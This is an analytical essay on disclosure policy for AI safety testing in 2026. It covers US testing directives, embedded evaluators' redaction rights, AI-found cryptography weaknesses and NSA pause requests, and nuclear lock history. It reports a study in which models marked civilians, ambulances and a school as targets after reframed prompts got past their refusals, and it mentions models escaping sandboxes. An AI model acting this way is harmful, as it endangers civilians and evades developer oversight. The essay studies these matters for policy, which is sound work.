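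In their own reports, the institutes usually give success rates but keep the most sensitive questions and answers private. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. These figures show that safeguards are improving without revealing how to defeat them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that named each of the models it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common method of getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

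A test can also reveal something unexpected, such as a weakness in cryptography, so testers need rules for disclosing those findings as well as expected ones.

### The directives of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump moved part of the testing into classified channels. In an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outside researchers have no right to see them.

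The order also set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The difference matters considerably if officials use the time to find software flaws and have them fixed. Lbath and colleagues found a range of median repair times, with a midpoint of about 108 days. At that median, vendors who fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day would complete about 18%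 of fixes in 30 days and 44% in 90. The trusted partners get further time before the public release, but the order does not specify how much.

Three days later the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI. It gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to write standard methods for testing national security AI. They had to send these methods to two White House advisers "for review prior to publication, where appropriate". This wording allows the methods to be published but does not commit the government to publishing them. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex within 90 days.

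NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of 2024, which had assigned the testing of commercial models to particular agencies, including nuclear testing to the NNSA. The new memorandum does not repeat that assignment, but it directs the Energy Department, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, so work like the nuclear classifier can continue.

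Companies also have a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the government. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without government approval, block, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing.

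The administration's main argument is that the government needs to adopt AI faster. According to the memorandum, earlier rules slowed adoption and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the new policy will give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced, secure and reliable systems and ensure responsible use. Officials also worried about the models companies were releasing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called models such as Anthropic's Mythos a category of "cyber weapons" and said that their makers had a duty to be careful, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

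There are also good reasons to classify a cyber benchmark. If its tasks became public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. The tasks might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers realistic. Neither reason applies to the rules for who tests what and when, or to a plain statement that a model has crossed the threshold.

Observers interpret the two directives differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious and custodial approach after a period of relatively few restrictions on companies. EPIC, a privacy group, takes nearly the opposite view of the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Both views can be right because the order adds scrutiny of companies' new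 models, while the memorandum loosens restrictions on the government's own use of AI.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The article reappeared two days later as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), with a warning that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many details were confidential. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unavailable. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House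 on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still seeking answers.

Congress as a whole did little. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after the president met AI executives in late September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The meeting produced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

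Some outside experts want a body that is independent of both the companies and the White House. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for one after incidents in which AI models broke out of sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run them. It notes that governments now see advanced AI as a strategic national asset. That strengthens the argument for independence, since officials who see a model as an asset have some reason to play down its faults. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the White House executive order on AI "AI Governance by Phone Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

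CAISSI could have been that body, but its independence is in doubt. In November the Associated Press found that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Reporting to the White House does not make a test result wrong, but if the methods and results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether politics affected them.

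The administration could publish the framework without revealing any dangerous capability, and could keep the benchmark tasks and detailed scores classified. A company deciding whether to join needs to know how long testing takes, who sees its model and what happens if officials find something alarming. Other governments and the public need much the same information to judge how useful a test is.

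### Vals AI's open study

The private evaluator Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) on 17 November. In it, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested whether commercial models would help an autonomous weapon find its targets. They covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The June executive order does not provide for this kind of test, because its benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities.

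The study had three parts:

- **Drone images.** The team built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine as a 3D scene, with soldiers, medics, journalists and civilians, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The models marked targets in pictures from attack, bomber and observer drones.
- **Battlefield survey.** The models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. Strikes followed positive reports, and the models then saw pictures of the aftermath. In one version they also chose where the drone went next.
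- **Satellite images.** The models marked and ranked targets in real images of the Minab school and the military complex beside it.

*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models tested identified targets immediately, and almost all did so after the researchers described the task differently. No company's classifier blocked any of the requests. The targets that the models marked in drone images often included civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many models also marked a school as a target.

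Most models continued the survey after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although a picture of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Of the models that stopped, most resumed when the researchers reframed the task.

The Vals AI study measures whether models will help with targeting much better than it measures how dangerous they are. It did not test how accurate the models were, whether their choices complied with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in a deployed weapon or a real American military workflow. Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated. The models gave only targeting information, and they typically refuse to make the decision to strike.

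A model's willingness to do the simplest tasks is hard to interpret, because a rescue team also needs to know whether people are visible in a drone picture, and a model that refused to answer would be useless to it. This ambiguity matters less in the survey, where the models could see that their reports led to deaths. It matters little where a model marked an ambulance as a target, since no rescue team would ask for that. Developers face a dilemma, because a model that distinguishes medics from soldiers more reliably would kill fewer medics but would also make a better weapon.

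The case for publishing these results is strong under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Anyone could find the way past the refusals by trying a few wordings, so secrecy would have protected very little. Companies that run closed models can also add a safeguard centrally and quickly. Publication helps less with Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the models in the study, because its weights are already public. The case is weaker for the nuclear risk indicators, because outsiders would find them hard to reconstruct and a reader could use them to avoid detection.

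Vals AI published many examples so that readers could judge whether the models behaved acceptably. The NNSA and Anthropic agreed on what counts as a failure because officials want no commercial chatbot to help design a nuclear weapon. But armed forces do want AI that identifies targets, so a government tester might not want to ask whether a model that does this is behaving acceptably. If a company responded to the study by making the military's version of its model more likely to refuse requests, it might need approval under NSPM-11, although it could still change the version it sells to other customers.

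### Who can cut an evaluator's report

Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than Vals AI, which had to send its requests from outside. In return, the company gets some control over what they publish. Two such arrangements, with different terms, began in the autumn of 2026.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them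 to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay or veto | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

As written, Anthropic's terms look somewhat stronger, because "narrow" is a tighter limit than "confidential", and a company can regard almost anything about an unreleased model as confidential. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a flaw that the company is still repairing, but it can also keep bad news from the public until after a product launch. Much depends on how each company uses these powers, and both arrangements are too new to tell.

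Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but examiners have access by law and report to a regulator, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it. They also cannot judge nuclear risks well, since that takes a security clearance and knowledge that only government scientists have. As a result, the evaluators with the strongest right to publish cannot test for the most dangerous knowledge, and the officials who can test for it publish almost nothing. An evaluator could at least mark where the company cut a report, give the general reason for each cut, and state whether the cuts changed its conclusions.

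## The NSA and cryptography research, 1977 to December 2026

Until the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few rivals in cryptography research. When university researchers began to publish in the field, the government spent about twenty years trying to limit what they could release, and mostly failed. In December 2026 the NSA was considering limits again, on AI companies whose models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Cryptographers face much the same choice about whether to publish as people who study military AI, because a paper on a weak cipher helps both the cipher's users and eavesdroppers.

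### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". It described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient holds the key that unlocks it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number.

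On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography could count as exports of technical data under the munitions rules, so authors might need a licence to publish them. Meyer gave only his home address, but the magazine *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own. The letter still led Hellman to present his students' papers at Cornell himself, because Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect students. It also led the MIT group to hold back copies of its RSA paper for several months while lawyers checked the rules.

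In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the munitions rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get a licence before publicly discussing cryptography, but the State Department kept the rules.

The NSA had a firmer legal basis when an inventor applied for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, even one developed with private money. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued such orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and against Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler. Anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. It withdrew the order against Nicolai and his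 partners in October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error but defended the other one. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that open publication could damage the agency's ability to read foreign messages and protect American ones. He asked academics for restraint and suggested that Congress might restrict a small core of technical information on cryptography.

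### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, the agency would ask for changes or deletions where it saw a danger, and the authors could refuse. An advisory committee would give an opinion on disputed cases. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown any need for restraints.

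Some authors sent in papers, and the agency objected to few of them. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper in which Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The case exposed the weakness of voluntary review: the NSA could persuade an author or employer who wanted good relations with the government, but it could not stop everyone who had a copy from releasing it.

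### Export controls in the 1990s

The government had more success restricting products. Encryption software was on the munitions list, and companies could generally sell mass-market programs abroad only if the keys had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using a network of university computers found the right one in three and a half hours.

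The Clinton administration also tried to keep strong encryption readable to the government. Its Clipper Chip of 1993 would have encrypted communications while government agencies held copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, as Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. Technology companies and security researchers opposed the plan, and the administration dropped it.

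Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter, so in 1995 he sued to challenge the export rules. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with her.

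Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. The appeals court had withdrawn its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the rules were lawful.

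The export controls failed mainly because strong encryption was available outside the United States. Foreign companies sold it, and the rules let American programmers export their source code in printed books, which people abroad could scan. The controls also did lasting damage to security. Many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak "export" keys long after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use them.

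### How long two secrets lasted

Two discoveries that governments withheld in the 1970s give some idea of how long outsiders take to find the same thing. One is differential cryptanalysis, a general way to attack ciphers. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, gets both encrypted with the same secret key, and notes how the results differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would in a perfect one, where all would be about equally likely. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key from this pattern.

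IBM researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard from 1977. The NSA knew about it too. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. Don Coppersmith of the IBM team confirmed in 1994 that the designers had chosen DES's internal tables to resist it. He explained that IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA because publishing the design principles would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

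DES users were protected from the start, because even Biham and Shamir's best attack needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. Designers of other ciphers had no such help. The same method broke FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT published in 1987, with a few thousand chosen messages. Secrecy also made critics distrust the NSA. They noticed unexplained changes to the DES tables and suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness, although the changes had made the cipher stronger.

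The other discovery is public-key cryptography. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, showed that it was possible in January 1970, almost seven years before Diffie and Hellman published the general idea. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what is essentially RSA in November 1973, about three and a half years before the MIT group did. Soon after Cocks, Malcolm Williamson found a method of agreeing on a secret key, less than three years before Diffie and Hellman published it. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997. The discovery exposed no flaw in older systems, so keeping it secret protected none of their users, and Britain gained little from being first.

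In these cases, withheld discoveries were rediscovered after roughly 3 to 16 years, but the cases are a poor sample. Outsiders mostly learn of a withheld discovery after someone rediscovers it, so the sample leaves out any that are still secret, and the typical wait may be longer. The researchers in both cases also worked without AI.

### Factoring records and paused research

In September 2026 people using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to graphics processors and ran them on idle machines. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now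 vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors.

The number of steps in the best publicly known factoring method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)),

where *N* is the number to factor. By this formula a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, while a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for websites that use RSA, takes tens of billions of times as much. The records therefore didn't threaten current RSA keys, and there was little reason to withhold them. The mathematics had been public for decades, and American standards had already ruled out 1,024-bit keys for most government uses.

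The NSA was worried about AI research on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report on private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their AI was progressing much faster than expected on this mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

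Two unnamed people quoted by Reuters said that OpenAI had paused its cryptography research, that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and that Google had brought its research almost to a standstill in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Axios was not sure that all three had paused. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

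Some research was still published during the pause. On 30 November Anthropic released results found by AI on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) reported that Anthropic had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. The new attack in the results needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so publication gave the designers of the new standards an early warning without giving attackers anything they could use soon.

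### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told owners of national security systems, which hold classified or sensitive military information, to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a separate statement, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move to post-quantum cryptography the same day.

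In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, a guess that was reasonable at the time but wrong. He also reported that the NSA told organisations to list where they use public-key algorithms, decide what to do with equipment they cannot update, and move web services to the current version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

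Experts immediately searched the instructions for clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Elliptic curves are an alternative to RSA that lets websites, messaging apps and Bitcoin use short keys. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that the widely used curve P-256 was broken.

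The NSA's instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agency may simply have been repeating existing policy. It tells operators to remove several common algorithms and suggests that larger versions of old ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of the algorithms it wants removed was approved for national security systems in the first place. Schneier's source is more direct evidence but is anonymous.

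Even if P-256 is broken, the attack may be impractical, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken once an attack works faster than its designers promised. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be an extraordinary result, but a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Later work could improve on such an attack, which would explain why officials called the matter urgent but also said there was no immediate threat. Nobody outside the group that knows the details can tell whether this explanation is correct.

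Partial disclosure also caused harm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security expert, warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that organisations might take down important systems by rushing their upgrades. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, posted only one short statement and did not name any affected algorithm. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy, so the best-informed experts could not correct the rumours.

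### What the companies disclosed and withheld

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) published it as *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Together with the government's statements, it leaves the public record as follows:

| Question | What was public by 7 December |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company separately, while testing unreleased models |
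| What kind are they? | Flaws in the underlying mathematics, not in one program |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Not named, but NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| How strong are the attacks? | No figures, only an assurance that the public faces no immediate threat |
| How and when did the models find them? | Methods and exact dates withheld |
| Who knows the details? | The two companies and the US government, but no full list of others |

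The companies also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement does not mention a pause, but it cites an article in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is unusual for companies to endorse that argument while reportedly holding back their own research at the government's request, and it suggests that they are more willing to keep results secret than to stop the research.

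### The proposed rules and their legal force

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three restrictions. People in the AI industry would need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking. The agency had already shared the proposals with AI companies.

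Reuters could not establish whether the government intended these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions. According to Geo News, clearances are common for employees doing sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

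The NSA has no obvious way to impose all of this under existing law. Officials normally cannot classify research that a company pays for itself, although the company cannot rely on NSDD-189 for protection, because that directive covers federally funded research. Export controls may give the government more leverage, since the Commerce Department already controls some code-breaking technology and the deemed-export rule covers foreign employees. But these controls would require a licence for certain foreigners rather than a clearance for every American, and they would generally not apply to findings a company had already published.

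The government may not need a new legal power to pause work, since three companies reportedly did so on request. The NSA also has influence over them because it reviews unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares this review to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such an informal arrangement is harder to challenge than the export rules were. Bernstein could sue because the State Department had told him he needed a licence, but a researcher whose employer has agreed to stop certain work has no comparable government decision to take to court.

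### The case for withholding

The main reason to keep the attacks secret is that replacing encryption takes years. Operators must find every place where they use an old algorithm, and they cannot update some equipment at all. Publishing a working attack now would expose banks, hospitals and armies that have started the replacement the NSA asked for but not finished it. Foreign agencies are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Secrecy cannot undo those recordings, but delaying their decryption still helps because many secrets matter less after a few years.

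OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports government control. On a podcast quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, he said that people who design a new algorithm must look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older algorithms still in use. Somebody therefore has to decide the order of the work, how experts verify new algorithms and "who sees what when". He said the government was right to decide that this choice belonged to it.

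Altman's argument supports coordination better than it supports a pause. If designers must look for attacks to build safe replacements, stopping that search also slows work on the replacements. He also has reason to want good relations with officials who can delay his company's models, although he might hold the same view anyway.

A pause has one advantage over secrecy, because it leaves no new results to steal. Intelligence officials fear that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the government should decide and thinks that it can restrict this kind of mathematics in practice. But he notes that the companies are still training more capable models, and that anyone who stole a model could use it to resume the code-breaking research. He expects a pause to gain between a few months and two years, during which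 defenders would not know what was about to break.

### The objections

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts more secrecy than some of her supporters suggest. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when users need time to protect themselves. She objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust an algorithm after many independent experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical result. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

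Castro, writing for ITIF, similarly argues that American consumers, businesses and agencies could be more exposed if American researchers cannot look for weaknesses. Blaze's work on the Clipper Chip supports his argument, because Blaze was an outsider who found a flaw in a system that the government had presented as secure. The history of DES also partly supports it. Public researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis independently, and in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, another attack, which the DES designers had apparently not prepared for.

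Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Estimates of how soon others could catch up vary. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. An investor quoted by Mowshowitz expects Chinese open-weight models to make such discoveries after six to nine months, and Mowshowitz himself expects about twelve. These are all guesses about models in general, and a model that can find a weakness will do so only once somebody gives it the task and enough computing power. The December announcements make it more likely that somebody will, because rivals now know there is something to find.

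Another objection is that the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. If it saw research before publication, it could use an attack for a while before telling anyone. Its record is mixed. It helped keep one attack secret, but DES, the cipher the public received, resisted that attack. Castro recalls a worse case, in which the NSA used its influence on a NIST standard to weaken it through a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST withdrew the algorithm after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

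Goldwasser, Altman and the companies all accept that working attacks should stay secret for a time. The two sides disagree more on the harder question of whether anyone outside government should keep looking for them. A compromise such as the small coordinating team that the NSA reportedly requested is better than a complete halt, provided that the team includes cryptographers who do not work for the agency and can object if a fix takes too long.

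### The 1970s and 2026 compared

In the 1970s few people had the knowledge. GCHQ's staff were bound by official secrecy, and IBM had a commercial and political interest in cooperating with the NSA. In 2026 private companies with international staff made the discoveries first, using models that they intend to sell. At least two of them independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which is strong evidence that rediscovery does not take long, even without a leak.

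The people who could rediscover the results have changed too. In the mid-1970s most cryptography experts worked in government, and Diffie, Hellman and Merkle were among very few academics who worked seriously on the subject. In 2026 a rival needs a sufficiently capable model to rediscover the results, and more organisations have one every year.

The repairs also take very different amounts of time. IBM built protection against differential cryptanalysis into DES before anyone used it, whereas the algorithms affected in 2026 are already in use almost everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported the NSA's statement that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. In 2022 the agency aimed to finish the post-quantum transition by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum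 Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to protect the key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as the deadline for everything else, although Otto reports 2030 for the whole transition.

The table shows the chance that a single rival finds the weakness before the repair is complete, for three of these dates. It uses the rediscovery formula given earlier and counts from December 2026 to the end of each period. The first two rows assume waits like those for differential cryptanalysis and for GCHQ's practical methods, and the third assumes an average wait of one year.

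| Average wait for rediscovery | Anthropic and OpenAI, mid-2027 | Key exchange in important federal systems, 2030 | Remaining federal systems, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 4% | 22% | 43% |
| 3 years | 18% | 74% | 95% |
| 1 year | 44% | 98% | over 99% |

If the wait is like that of the 1970s, the two companies will probably finish their own migration in time. The government probably won't, unless the weakness proves as hard to find as differential cryptanalysis. The figures may be too low because the companies found the weaknesses some time before December and several rivals may be searching. They may be too high if the attacks need far more computing power than a rival can spare. Because the figures depend on the rival's own search, a pause in American research would change them only by removing the risk that a rival steals new results. But it would make American companies less likely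 to discover that another algorithm, perhaps one of the replacements, also needs repair.

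## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology with rivals, 1961 to 2007

The American government tried to keep cryptography research from its rivals, but it has sometimes shared nuclear weapon safety technology with them. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about a new lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. It later refused to explain more advanced locks to China and Pakistan, but in the 1990s it worked with Russia on the safety of warheads. In his 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these four decisions and attributes them to how complex the technology was and how well the engineers on the two sides knew each other.

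### How the devices work

The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until somebody enters a set code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Early American versions were electromechanical switches with a single four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief with enough time could try them all, so later designs used longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. With a six-digit code, a thief who gets ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the right one.

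A good code on a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is useless if a thief can cut out the lock and connect a battery behind it. Designers therefore bury the lock among the weapon's other parts. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

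An environmental sensing device, which needs no code, keeps the arming circuit disconnected until the weapon has been through the conditions of a real flight. In a missile warhead, for example, accelerometers can detect that the missile is flying. A warhead in a stolen lorry never goes through these conditions, so it stays unarmed.

American warheads also have parts that guard against accidents. A "strong link" is a switch that lets power through only after it receives a specific pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, and it breaks early in a fire or crash. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon's chance of an unintended nuclear explosion be at most one in a million in an accident and one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. For an arsenal of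 10,000 weapons, the lifetime limit adds up to a chance of about one in 100,000.

### Why a state may want its enemy to have them

A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city, and the United States might have retaliated before anyone in Washington knew it was a mistake. Americans therefore had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. The yearly risk is roughly

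*n* × *p*,

where *n* is the number of weapons ready for use and *p* is the chance that somebody uses any one of them without authority that year. A lock that cuts *p* by 90% cuts the whole risk by 90%, provided that *n* stays the same.

The lock may itself raise *n*, because a government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons on alert, or move them closer to a border where junior officers control them. In this example, the lock would do more harm than good if *n* rose more than tenfold. Such a rise seems unlikely for a superpower that already has thousands of weapons on alert. But outsiders believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would put *n* close to zero, and a lock that persuaded its generals to keep even a few dozen weapons assembled could have increased the danger. Nobody outside these governments has good figures for either quantity. Before helping,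 a government should at least find out how its rival plans to deploy the safer weapons.

### The Soviet Union in the 1960s

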